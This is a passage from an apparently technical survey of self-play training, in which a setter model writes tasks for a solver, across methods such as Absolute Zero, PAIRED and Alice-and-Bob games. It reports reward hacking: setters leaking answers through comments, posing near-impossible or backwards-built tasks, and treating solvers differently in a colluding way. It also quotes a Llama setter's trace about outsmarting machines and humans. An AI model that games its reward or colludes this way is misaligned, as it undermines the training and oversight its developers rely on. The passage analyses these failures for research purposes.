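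- In induction, it sees several input–output pairs and a short message from the setter, and writes a program that fits them. Further pairs, which the solver doesn't see, test the result.

Python runs each proposed program before the solver sees the task. The program has to return a value without an error, avoid a list of forbidden modules (including those for random numbers, dates and parallel processing), and return the same value when called twice. The published code makes both calls in one Python process. It would miss programs like those Pu and colleagues found, because Python chooses its random ordering only once, when a process starts.

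The training worked well for a method with no human-written problems. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen code model improved its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain came from mathematics, which the model had not practised directly. Qwen code models with three and fourteen billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points, while an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gained 3.2.

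It is less clear how much of this came from rewarding the setter. With the general-purpose seven-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 39.8 to 46.8 when both roles were trained, and to 45.4 when only the solver was trained. So the setter's reward accounts for at most 1.4 of the 7.0 points, and without error bars even that could be chance. The setter still changed without its own training, because it shared its parameters with the improving solver. Showing the setter earlier tasks and asking for something different had a larger effect. Without those examples, the average fell to 43.8.

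The setter did learn to write more complex programs. Some of that complexity was unnecessary, because the solver reproduced the same behaviour with programs that scored, on average, 0.27 points lower on a standard measure of code complexity. That difference is small, and much less severe than the collapse into convoluted theorems described in a later section. When asked to build new programs out of old ones, the setter often just returned the old program's result, which added no difficulty.

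Some programs also contained comments explaining what the code did, or variables that gave away the answer. The researchers removed the comments in one test and the variables in another, and performance dropped both times. They suggest that comments act as hints, making some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. The reward gives the setter a reason to provide such hints, but only up to a point. The setter receives nothing for an impossible task, 0.875 if a hint lets the solver succeed once in eight attempts, and less if the hint is more helpful than that.

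The researchers also reported what they call an "uh-oh moment". At step 132, while reasoning about a task to write, the Llama model set out to create an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function", then wrote the line quoted earlier about outsmarting machines and humans. Much of the trace reads like an exaggeration of the setter's prompt, which had asked for a difficult program and described the exercise as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". The trace is therefore weak evidence of a hostile goal, but it does show a setter aiming at convolution for its own sake, which the reward would favour if the solver occasionally succeeded. The researchers saw several worrying traces from this model and concluded that such training still needs oversight.

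### Self-questioning without an answer key

Chen and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter Qwen models and compared several ways of training the setter. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs for the trained models. "Format reward only" means the solver was rewarded for putting its answer in the correct format, whether or not the answer was right.

| | Before training | Format reward only | Setter never updated | Setter updated every 5 steps |
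|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 55.3 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Programming | 32.0 | not tested | 34.3 | 39.1 |

On linear equations, 11 of the 16 points gained could come from learning the answer format. Training the setter raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.8 points compared with never updating it. That is encouraging, but the standard deviations between runs reached 2.5 points, and the equation and programming tests had only 100 and 123 questions. The result also depended on how often the setter was updated. On both linear equations and programming, updating it every ten steps gave lower accuracy than never updating it.

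Chen and colleagues print some of the setter's arithmetic problems to show how they became harder. The first was 563 + 247 − 189. By step 20, the setter was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver's printed answer was 235 because it rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3. If most of its attempts made the same mistake, majority voting would have rewarded 235 and penalised the correct answer. Chen and colleagues warn of this risk in general terms, and this example shows how easily it could arise once the setter writes problems that the solver doesn't reliably get right.

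### Language Self-Play and the quality score

Kuba and colleagues worked with open-ended instructions, which lack the correct answers that programs and arithmetic have. They used a three-billion-parameter Llama model as both setter and solver, and penalised both roles for moving too far from the original model, partly to stop the setter from writing meaningless text. Despite the penalty, the model still learned to answer most requests in Python when trained with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, as described in the previous section.

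The reward model probably contributed as much to this failure as the game did. With the same reward model, Kuba and colleagues found that higher rewards did not lead to better benchmark results for any of their methods, including ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written instructions. They switched to a different reward model, Skywork, for the main experiments, and they added the quality score described in the previous section, which gives one point for each of seven criteria. Two criteria concern the instruction, such as whether it is clear and specific, and five concern the response.

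GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. Ties count separately, and the original model scores about 33% against itself, so anything higher is an improvement. Self-play reached a win rate of 40.1% without the quality score and 40.6% with it, while reinforcement learning on human-written instructions reached 40.9%. The half-point difference between the two self-play results is about four instructions. A 40% win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points here, so this comparison provides no real evidence that the quality score helps.

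A second experiment gives more support for using the score. Kuba and colleagues started from the model they had already trained on human-written instructions, which had a win rate of 40.9%. Further self-play lowered the win rate to 40.0% without the score and raised it to 43.1% with it. The 3.1-point gap is about 25 instructions, roughly a third of them from Vicuna, a group of 80 conversational prompts. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

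Neither experiment tests whether the quality score prevents the original failure. Both used Skywork, and the paper doesn't report that either zero-sum run degenerated into nonsense. The claim that training could continue more or less indefinitely with the score is based on what Kuba and colleagues saw while developing the method.

### Drift towards hard tasks and towards easy ones

The example instructions that Kuba and colleagues print do seem to move towards the impossible. After 500 iterations, the setter generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language, able to compile and run, in under 1,000 characters. The solver's answers described the last two requests as challenging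 "if not impossible" but still offered designs. Three examples can't establish a trend, but the zero-sum reward does favour this direction.

A setter can also drift towards easy tasks. Allen and Stäblein describe both kinds of drift in a model with half a billion parameters in *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a 2026 Stanford course report. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 44 from 26, 4 and 2 with (26 − 4) × 2. A program that tries every combination removed unsolvable puzzles before they reached the solver.

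In one run, the setter earned a reward only for puzzles with a solver success rate s between 0.05 and 0.75. It learned quickly and was only weakly penalized for moving away from its starting point. The solver came to solve almost everything the setter wrote, and the setter's reward fell to zero. A reward with this shape cannot correct the drift, because once every puzzle in a batch is too easy, they all earn the same amount and the setter gets no indication that a harder one would be better.

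Another run used slower learning and a stronger penalty. Its reward was 1 − 2.5|s − 0.4|, with a minimum of zero, so it peaked at s = 0.4 and fell gradually on both sides. Half of the solver's puzzles came from a fixed dataset. This time the setter's puzzles were too hard. On steps with any usable puzzles, the mean solve rate was 0.17, and it never exceeded 0.375. A software error also rounded the number of solvable puzzles down to a multiple of eight, so batches with fewer than eight lost all of them, and the setter received no reward on 71% of steps.

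In both runs the setter received very little reward, although puzzles with a higher reward existed, so these were training failures and not degenerate equilibria. The experiment doesn't show which setting determined the direction of the drift, because Allen and Stäblein changed the learning rate, the penalty, the reward and the data mixture together.

Fixing the software error raised the solve rate past the 0.4 target, but the solver did not benefit. It solved held-out puzzles in 45.5% of attempts, compared with 54.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the fixed dataset. The test had only 50 puzzles and each method had one run, so the exact ranking may not hold. The model may also have been too small to write good puzzles. Even after supervised training on about 400,000 examples, only about 20% of its puzzles had a solution, although nearly all had the right format.

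### Signs in the solve-rate distribution

An average solve rate can hide most of these problems. If half the tasks in a batch have s = 0 and half have s = 1, the average is 0.5, which looks ideal, but the solver learns nothing. It's better to record how many tasks have each value of s at every step, and to count invalid tasks separately. Allen and Stäblein's software logged a solve rate of 0 whenever a batch had no usable puzzles, which pulled the overall average down to 0.05 and made the remaining puzzles look harder than they were.

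The reward rule predicts the solver success rate around which tasks should cluster, for example about 0.26 with Absolute Zero's rule and eight attempts. If tasks cluster at a different rate and the setter's reward is low, the likely cause is a training failure. If they cluster at the predicted rate but accuracy on the target problems doesn't improve, the reward itself may be at fault.

Under Absolute Zero's rule, a cluster of tasks with exactly one success in eight attempts is worth checking, because some of them may be close to impossible. A task that the solver solves on 2% of attempts will produce exactly one success in eight about 14% of the time, and will then earn the setter 0.875. Another 32 attempts at a sample of these tasks would show whether they are hard or close to impossible.

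When majority voting replaces an answer key, the distribution of success rates shows how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. Even a small set of problems with known answers would reveal cases where the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer, as happened with Pu and colleagues' solver.

A designer can also set aside some tasks with middling solve rates and retest the solver on them after it has trained on similar ones. If the solve rate hasn't changed, the tasks may depend on chance or have faulty answers. If it has risen but accuracy on the target problems hasn't, the solver is learning something other than what the designer wanted.

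## Requiring the setter to show that its task can be done

A reward like the one in *Absolute Zero* discourages impossible tasks by giving the setter no reward when every attempt fails, but the setter then also gets no reward for a sound task that is slightly too hard. Another approach is to let the setter pose only tasks that it has already done or can answer itself. The designer then knows that the task is possible, however badly the solver does.

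### Alice and Bob

The rule goes back to the "Alice and Bob" games in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017). Alice, the setter, defines the task through its actions rather than in words. It acts in a simulated world for a while and then stops, and Bob, the solver, takes over. In the "repeat" form of the game, the world resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the "reverse" form, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to restore the original state.

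If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −γ t_B

where γ is a scaling factor. The two share a limit of t_max steps, and if Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_max − t_A.

The maze experiments use γ = 0.1 and t_max = 80. If Alice opens a door in 10 steps and Bob needs 25, Alice earns 0.1 × (25 − 10) = 1.5 and Bob gets −2.5. If Bob never manages it, t_B is 70 and Alice earns 6. But if Alice spends 30 steps on a task that Bob then fails, t_B is 50 and Alice earns only 2. When Bob fails, Alice earns γ(t_max − 2t_A), which falls with every step Alice takes and reaches zero at 40 steps. Alice therefore does best with the quickest task that Bob can't yet do, which should be only a little beyond Bob's current ability.

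This game also has a good equilibrium, at least in small, predictable worlds that can be reset or perfectly reversed. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that at this equilibrium Bob must know the quickest way between any two states. If Bob were slower than necessary at some task, Alice could pose that task, do it the quick way and earn a positive reward. Bob could then improve by copying the quick way, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. The argument assumes that Alice can switch to any task at once. When training changes Alice only a little at a time, the guarantee covers only the tasks she already sometimes poses, and with neural networks there is no guarantee.

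The experiments mixed self-play with practice on a separate target task. In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice moved from tasks involving one object to tasks involving two and then three, and Bob learned the target task much faster than an agent without self-play. On Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to escape a valley, the method did about as well as the leading exploration methods of the time, while ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Self-play also beat an exploration bonus at training soldiers in the game StarCraft. These comparisons count only the practice on the target task, not the self-play. The benefit depended on how closely Alice's tasks resembled the target. The target maze always started dark, and the repeat form worked poorly when only 30% of self-play rounds started that way.

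### How Alice gets stuck

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues tried the method on a maze with continuous movement. Alice started at the goal and moved away, and Bob had to return to it. Bob never learned to reach the goal from at least 40% of the starting positions. To explain why, they built a simpler world in which they set Bob's ability by hand. The following numbers are illustrative, with γ = 1, a limit of 100 steps, and both agents moving one metre per step.

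1. Bob can return from anywhere within 5 metres of the goal. Alice learns to walk 6 metres and stop. Bob fails, so t_B is 94 and Alice earns 88.
2. Bob improves quickly and can now return from 15 metres away. From Alice's usual spot the return takes 6 steps, the same as Alice took, so Alice earns 0.
3. Alice's behaviour varies slightly from round to round, and it sometimes stops at 5 metres or at 8. Those tasks also earn 0.
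4. Since every reward is the same, training has no reason to change Alice in any direction. A walk of 16 metres would earn 68, but Alice never tries one.
5. Bob goes on practising tasks that it has already mastered.

This is a training failure, not a degenerate equilibrium, because a better strategy exists for Alice. The Countdown setter whose puzzles all became too easy was stuck for the same reason. In the maze, Alice's policy also tended to settle on a single direction, so it neglected other positions that Bob could not handle. Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated swimming worm, where Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction.

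They had dismissed an earlier criticism from some of the same researchers because Bob is unlikely to improve so suddenly in practice. This objection is fair for the simple world, where Florensa and colleagues imposed the jump themselves. It is less convincing for the maze, where Bob learned in the normal way and Alice still got stuck, although the maze result doesn't show whether she got stuck because of Bob's speed or because she kept to a single direction. The method Florensa and colleagues propose has no learned setter that could get stuck. It finds positions from which the solver succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, then takes random actions from there to find new ones. In a world where most moves can be undone, the new positions are very likely to be solvable too.

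### Learning from the setter's demonstration

A setter that has done its own task has also produced a solution that the solver can imitate. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used such solutions to train a simulated robot arm. The setter, Alice, moved objects around a table for a fixed number of steps, and the solver, Bob, then had to produce the same arrangement from the same start. Alice earned a reward of 5 if Bob failed and 0 if he succeeded. She also earned 1 for any valid goal and lost 3 for placing objects outside the working area.

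Whenever Bob failed, it was also trained to imitate Alice's recorded actions. The researchers left out goals that Bob had reached, because Alice might have reached them by accident and by a roundabout route. They tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking blocks, none of which they had set as training tasks. Bob learned all four, but without the imitation it failed at every one. An agent trained directly on these tasks with a hand-designed curriculum never learned to lift or stack. The demonstrations therefore mattered at least as much for teaching Bob as for ruling out impossible goals, probably because a solver that always fails learns nothing from its own attempts. The method needs a simulator that can return Bob to Alice's starting point.

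*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to language models that carry out tasks in simulated households, science laboratories and phone apps. The setter explores, declares a task and carries it out, and the software saves the resulting state. The solver starts from the same place and passes if it makes the same changes. The setter can also save intermediate states, so that a solver that fails the task still earns credit for the share of those states it reached. The table gives success rates in per cent on separate test tasks.

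| | Household | Science | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setter writes the task without acting | 59.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Setter carries out the task first | 65.7 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| With credit for intermediate states | 84.3 | 42.9 | 59.7 |

The gain from the first row to the second is large in two of the three worlds, but it isn't all due to proof that the task is possible. In the first row, the setter supplied no end state, so Liu and colleagues graded the solver against the most common result of its own attempts. The second row therefore has better grading as well as feasible tasks.

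The setter earned a bonus for each intermediate state it declared, which could have encouraged padding. The average number rose from about 0.8 to 2.3, but a larger share of the setter's actions contributed to the final result than in a version without intermediate states, so padding does not seem to have become widespread. Although the saved state proves that the solver can reach it, the instruction may not identify that state. If a setter moves one cup to the sink and writes "tidy the kitchen", a solver that tidies the kitchen properly will fail. The filter checks that the setter dealt with every object or app named in the instruction, but this might not catch the mismatch.

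### Setters that answer their own questions

A mathematics question has no end state to reach, so the setter has to answer the question itself to show that it can be done. In *SAGE*, a method tested on models with one to four billion parameters, the setter earns a reward only if its own answer is correct and the solver's is wrong. The method checks programming answers by running code and uses another language model to judge mathematical ones. It improved results by up to 10% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Removing the opponent while keeping the checked rewards cut the improvement by 40–70%, so much of the gain, though not all, depended on competition.

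If the setter answers correctly with probability a and the solver with probability p, the setter's expected reward is proportional to

a(1 − p).

An impossible task earns nothing because a = 0. If the two models are equally good at a question, a = p and the reward is p(1 − p), which Foster and colleagues call learnability. This reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a coin flip, which each model guesses right half the time. The setter can earn far more from a question where it has an advantage, for example 0.81 when a = 0.9 and p = 0.1. Two copies of one model have the same skills, so the advantage has to come from information that only the setter has.

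Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, deliberately gave their setter such an advantage. In their method, PasoDoble, the setter reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer, which becomes the answer key. The solver makes six attempts, and s is the share that match the key. The setter earns 1.1 − s plus a small bonus for variety, but it earns nothing when s is 0.2 or less, because a low s often means the key is wrong. The setter therefore earns most when exactly two attempts match.

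To test this filter, Zhang and colleagues compared the setter's keys with answers from GPT-5 mini. The two agreed 31% of the time when s was 0.2 or less, 73% when s was between 0.2 and 1, and 90% when s was 1, meaning every attempt matched. The filter helps, but the solver trained only on the middle group, where about a quarter of the keys were probably wrong.

The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, for two sizes of Qwen3 model.

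| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play, after practice with the answer format | 24.6 | 41.5 |
| Self-play with a frozen setter | 36.1 | 46.8 |
| Self-play with a trained setter | 38.3 | 51.2 |
| Random rewards, but 0 for bad formatting | 32.2 | not tested |
| Entirely random rewards | 0.8 | not tested |

Freezing the setter lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.4 points in all six models that Zhang and colleagues tried. This consistency makes the result better evidence for training the setter than the single comparison in Absolute Zero. Even so, with a frozen setter, the smaller model in the table kept 84% of its gain and the larger one kept 55%.

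In the random-reward tests, a coin toss replaced the comparison with the setter's answer. Accuracy collapsed when badly formatted output could earn a reward. When such output always earned 0, accuracy ended 7.6 points above its starting level, more than half of the full method's 13.7-point gain. So a good part of the apparent improvement in reasoning may come from learning to format answers correctly. The other six points support the claim that the solver learns from the setter's answers, though the test used only one model and also made the setter's reward partly random.

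Having a passage to read lets a setter write correct keys for questions that its twin finds hard. GPT-5 judged that the setter had copied 40–49% of its questions from the text, and at most stages of training more than half of the answers could be worked out from the passage alone. On the benchmarks, which gave it no passage, a trained setter scored 27.8% and its solver 39.6%. Removing the passages lowered the four-billion-parameter solver's accuracy by 5 points but slightly raised the accuracy of the two smallest models, perhaps because their setters did not understand the text well enough to write correct keys.

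### Tasks built backwards

A setter can also give itself an advantage by starting from the answer. It can multiply two primes, 1,009 and 2,003, and ask for the factors of the product, 2,021,027. The setter does one multiplication, while a solver that tries the primes in order finds a factor on its 169th division. With ten-digit primes, the setter still does only one multiplication, but the solver may have to try hundreds of millions of primes. Faster factoring methods exist, but on ordinary computers every known method becomes impractical when the numbers are large enough.

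Functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse are called one-way functions. *Resource Bounded Unprovability of Computational Lower Bounds* explains that modern cryptography assumes they exist. They can't exist if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. A setter doesn't need to know whether one-way functions exist, because its task only has to be hard for one particular solver.

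The factoring task earns the setter nearly 1 under the a(1 − p) rule, compared with 0.25 for a useful question that both models get right half the time. Yet the task is possible, clearly worded and correctly answered. The solver always fails and learns nothing when the primes are large. It occasionally succeeds with smaller ones, and the setter can keep adding digits, as in Wei and colleagues' long-multiplication strategy.

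The reverse form of Alice and Bob has the same loophole, because Alice shows that it can get from one state to another, but Bob has to go the other way. On Mountain Car, coasting downhill is much easier than climbing back, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat form there. They also warn that if some moves are hard to undo, Alice may concentrate on those moves and leave Bob without practice at anything else.

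The most direct remedy is to require the setter to solve the task exactly as it poses it. A designer could give a fresh copy of the setter only the number 2,021,027 and reward the question only if that copy finds the factors. This removes the setter's private knowledge, but it also rejects sound questions that neither model can answer unaided. PAIRED, covered in the next section, uses a second solver that did not build the task to show that it can be done. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) similarly rewards the setter of an optimisation problem only if the problem has a feasible, bounded solution and has been solved to optimality.

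Simpler measures leave gaps. A list of forbidden modules, like the one in *Absolute Zero*, can keep out ready-made cryptographic functions, but the setter can still multiply numbers without a module. A minimum solve rate, as in PasoDoble, rejects numbers that are far too large, but the setter can respond by choosing smaller ones. Many tasks built backwards are good practice, so banning them all would be a mistake. For example, a setter can differentiate a function and ask for the integral of the result, and the solver will learn techniques that it can use elsewhere. Limiting how many tasks of one kind enter training seems more sensible.

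### An independent check on the setter's answers

Even strong models sometimes get their own questions wrong. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 problems with answers and then attempted everyone else's. The contest involved no training, so it shows what setters do when they are only asked for hard problems. If any solver's answer differed from the setter's, a separate call to GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem had exactly one well-defined answer and chose the correct answer from those submitted.

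The check removed 11 of the 570 problems. It skipped problems on which every solver agreed with the author, which made up about 39% of the 559 that remained, so the 11 came from roughly 350.

Some models wrote a sound question but answered it wrongly. One question from Kimi-K2.5 was how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Kimi-K2.5 answered 199, but the correct answer is 98, which most of the other models gave. Under SAGE's rule, a setter would get no reward for this question, and PasoDoble would either discard it or train the solver on the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues instead correct the answer and keep the question, but they limit the model's credit for it to the average difficulty of the problems that model answered correctly. A training scheme could do the same if it had a verifier stronger than the setter.

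The reliability of the verifier is harder to judge. When Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. The remaining 2.5% is about ten problems, almost as many as the original check removed in the whole contest, so the two models may disagree about a large share of the problems that either would exclude. The original verifier, GPT-5.4, was also a contestant and the highest-rated solver.

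The contest includes a partial test for tasks built backwards from their answers, since a model that can run code could easily multiply large primes and ask for the factors. Solvers got 21.1% of the hardest set of problems wrong when only they could run code, and 21.8% when the setters could run it too. The setters evidently did not rely on heavy computation to make problems hard, but nobody had trained them on a reward that favours doing so.

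## Rewarding regret with a second solver for comparison

A setter that answers its own question may rely on private knowledge, such as the primes it multiplied to create a factoring problem. PAIRED, the method introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoids this by comparing two solvers, neither of which built the task. The protagonist is the solver the designer wants to improve. The antagonist attempts the same environments, and its score serves as an estimate of the best possible score. The setter's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.

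### The three-player game

If U_A is the antagonist's score in an environment and U_P is the protagonist's, the setter's reward is

regret = U_A − U_P.

| Environment | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The setter gets no reward at either extreme of difficulty, and the designer doesn't have to choose a target success rate. Once the protagonist also scores 0.8 in the useful environment, the regret there is 0 and the setter has to find another environment to be rewarded.

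One round of training runs as follows.

1. The setter builds an environment. In the maze experiments, it places the solver, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. Both solvers make several attempts at it.
3. The software estimates the regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the setter and the antagonist to raise the regret, and the protagonist to lower it.

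The antagonist is therefore the setter's ally. In some experiments, each solver learned from its own score instead of from regret. Neither solver can affect the other's score, so this removes some noise without changing which actions are best for each solver. It led to more complex mazes, but the runs used for the transfer tests below trained the solvers on regret.

Regret is also higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, as long as the protagonist fails at both. In a maze, a solver that reaches the goal in M steps out of a maximum of T scores 1 − 0.9M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 25 steps scores 0.91 and one that needs 125 scores 0.55. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the setter gets a higher reward for the shorter one. The setter should therefore begin with the simplest mazes that the protagonist can't solve and move on to harder ones as the protagonist learns.

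### What the theorem guarantees

The aim is a policy with minimax regret, meaning its largest regret in any environment is as small as possible. This differs from maximizing the worst-case score. Suppose a cautious policy scores 0 in each of two environments, while a bold one scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The cautious policy has the better worst-case score, but its largest regret is 100, while the bold policy's is 1.

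Under the theorem, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the three players are at a Nash equilibrium and the setter and antagonist cannot gain by changing their strategies together. In the proof, the setter and antagonist count as one player because both earn the regret. The protagonist earns minus the regret, so this two-player game is zero-sum. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so the players are at an equilibrium of this game too. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's strategy at such an equilibrium minimises the most that the other side can win, which is the worst-case regret.

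The theorem needs its second condition because the players can be at a Nash equilibrium even when the protagonist has learned nothing. Suppose neither solver ever moves and the setter builds only impossible mazes. If the setter alone switches to a solvable maze, both solvers still score 0, so it gains nothing. If the antagonist alone learns to navigate, it gains nothing either, because the maze is still impossible. Only a joint change by the setter and the antagonist would produce any regret, and the second condition is that they have already made every profitable change of this kind.

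Without that assumption, the paper proves only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret to zero, so at an equilibrium the regret can't be positive in the environment the setter chooses. If it were positive in another environment, the setter would switch to that one. Two solvers that never move satisfy this weaker guarantee.

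Something close to this happened when the researchers tried a setter that went through the grid square by square, choosing what to put in each. The solvers it trained could only complete mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the setter described above. The researchers suspect that the untrained square-by-square setter built mostly impossible mazes, so the solvers had nothing to learn from and the setter had no regret to guide it. They advise designers to check that a setter choosing at random can produce solvable tasks.

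### Results in mazes and on a simulated robot

The researchers tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people, which none had seen in training. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, over five training runs with ten attempts each.

| Setter | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40 | 18 |
| Rewarded for lowering the solver's score | 10 | 0 |
| Random placement | 0 | 0 |

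The differences are large, but 18% is only nine successes in 50 attempts. The researchers also chose the training settings using a separate group of mazes that included another labyrinth, so the test mazes were new to the solvers but similar to some used for tuning.

The researchers ran a second experiment on a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, in which the setter applied extra turning forces to the joints. They raised the setter's maximum strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over the first 300 iterations. A setter rewarded for lowering the solver's score then drove that score to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED setter left the task solvable, and its protagonist coped better when the researchers later changed the robot's mass and friction.

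### Collusion when the setter acts during play

Dharna and colleagues report that training failed in a different robotics experiment, in which the PAIRED researchers let the setter change the resistance of a robot's joints during an attempt. The setter appeared to distinguish between the two solvers, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist.

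A simple example shows why this increased the setter's reward. Suppose that under equal conditions the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.2, for a regret of 0.6. If the setter makes the task trivial for the antagonist and impossible for the protagonist, the scores become 1 and 0, and the regret rises to 1, the maximum. Neither version of the task is worth setting, and the regret would be 0 if both solvers played the same version (1 − 1 for the trivial one and 0 − 0 for the impossible one). Regret therefore gives worthless tasks a score of 0 only when both solvers play the same task.

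Dharna and colleagues did not fully establish how the setter recognised the solvers, but they make two unconfirmed suggestions. The solvers may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current position showed which one was controlling it. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the setter could recognise.

The choice of remedy depends on how the setter told the two solvers apart. If it was responding only to the robot's position, a protagonist that moved exactly like the antagonist would have received the same gentle treatment, so the protagonist's failure to find this better strategy was a training failure. If the setter had some other cue, such as which solver played first, copying the antagonist would not have helped. The setter could then have kept its reward at 1 whatever the protagonist did, which would be a degenerate equilibrium.

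Either way, the setter needed to act during play and to observe something that differed between the solvers. A designer can prevent this by making the setter choose the whole environment before either solver starts. The published hopper experiment worked much like this. The setter's only input was the time step, and both solvers received the same forces, so the forces could change during an attempt but could not depend on which solver was playing.

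When a setter has to react during play, an auditor can record the forces it applies during each solver's attempts and replay them on the other solver. If the gap between the solvers' scores shrinks sharply or reverses, the setter was probably treating them differently. The same concern applies to a language model that plays a customer over several turns of conversation. A setter that writes the full task in advance can't adjust it to the solver reading it, although the text could still contain a private code, which a later section covers.

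### When one solver falls behind

The setter can choose environments that happen to suit the antagonist, so giving both solvers the same environments doesn't guarantee a useful comparison. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* documents this in a car-racing simulator, where the setter designs a track by placing 12 points. Early in training, the setter found tracks on which the protagonist did badly, and the protagonist never caught up. After about two million steps, the tracks became much simpler. After five million, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, although both solvers had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

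Regret rewards the setter for easy tracks that one solver can drive and the other can't, so the setter had no incentive to stop proposing them. In theory, the protagonist should quickly learn to drive such tracks. Here it did not, perhaps because it had learned driving habits on the early tracks that were hard to unlearn.

The paper tested two main repairs. The first gave the setter and both solvers an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. The second trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, which by construction can already do the task. The next table gives the average percentage of attempts solved on 12 test mazes after training on mazes with 25 blocks. The last row shows a method without a trained setter, which the next subsection describes.

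| Method | Attempts solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24 |
| With imitation | 18 |
| With the entropy bonus | 45 |
| With both | 59 |
| Robust replay of random mazes | 64 |

Imitation helped only when combined with the entropy bonus, and the best combination varied between worlds. In car racing, having each solver imitate the other worked best and clearly beat robust replay. When the training mazes could have up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation.

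Part of the improvement may come from restoring the setter's entropy bonus, which was used in the original PAIRED transfer tests but not in the version of PAIRED in this table. For mazes, the results give little reason to prefer a trained setter over a good way of choosing among random mazes.

The antagonist can fall behind too. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, point out that if the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist only has to match it. The setter then earns nothing from harder tasks, and the protagonist's training stalls. Their remedy is to treat whichever solver does better as the antagonist. With scores R_A and R_P, the setter earns

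max(R_A, R_P) − (R_A + R_P)/2,

which is half the gap between them. If the original antagonist scores 0.4 and the protagonist 0.7, the ordinary regret is −0.3, but the new reward is 0.15.

Gur and colleagues trained solvers to fill in forms and move between pages on websites that the setter assembled from 40 components. On many early sites, almost every action was wrong and both solvers scored about equally badly, so regret was a poor guide to which sites were suitable. They added a second term to the setter's objective, which encouraged larger sites when the better solver was succeeding and smaller ones when it was failing. The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. With both changes, the solvers completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on test sites they had not trained on.

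However, the PAIRED researchers had tried almost the same change to the regret on their mazes, and it did worse than a fixed antagonist. They suggest that the setter and antagonist coordinate less well when the antagonist's identity keeps changing. This weakens the case for the new formula as a general improvement. The size term is easier to recommend, since it improved results on the websites with either version of the regret.

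### Replaying stored environments

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that regret can be useful without a trained setter. The method builds on Prioritized Level Replay, in which a program generates random environments and stores those with the highest estimated value for learning. Each round uses either a stored environment or a new one. A trained setter adapts slowly because its parameters change only a little at a time, whereas a store can switch to a different environment at once.

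Jiang and colleagues model the store and the random generator as two setters that take turns. Suppose the store supplies a fraction p of the training rounds and always picks the environments with the highest regret. If scores range from B⁻ to B⁺, they prove that at equilibrium the solver's worst-case regret is within

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the best possible. With scores from 0 to 1 and p = 0.5, this is 1, which guarantees nothing. With p = 0.95 it is 0.1, and with p = 1 it is 0.

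The result suggests training the solver only on environments from the store. In this version, called robust, the solver still attempts new random environments, but only to estimate their regret. It performed better in experiments even though it discards training data. In car racing, replacing the random generator with a PAIRED setter restored much of the track complexity that PAIRED alone had lost.

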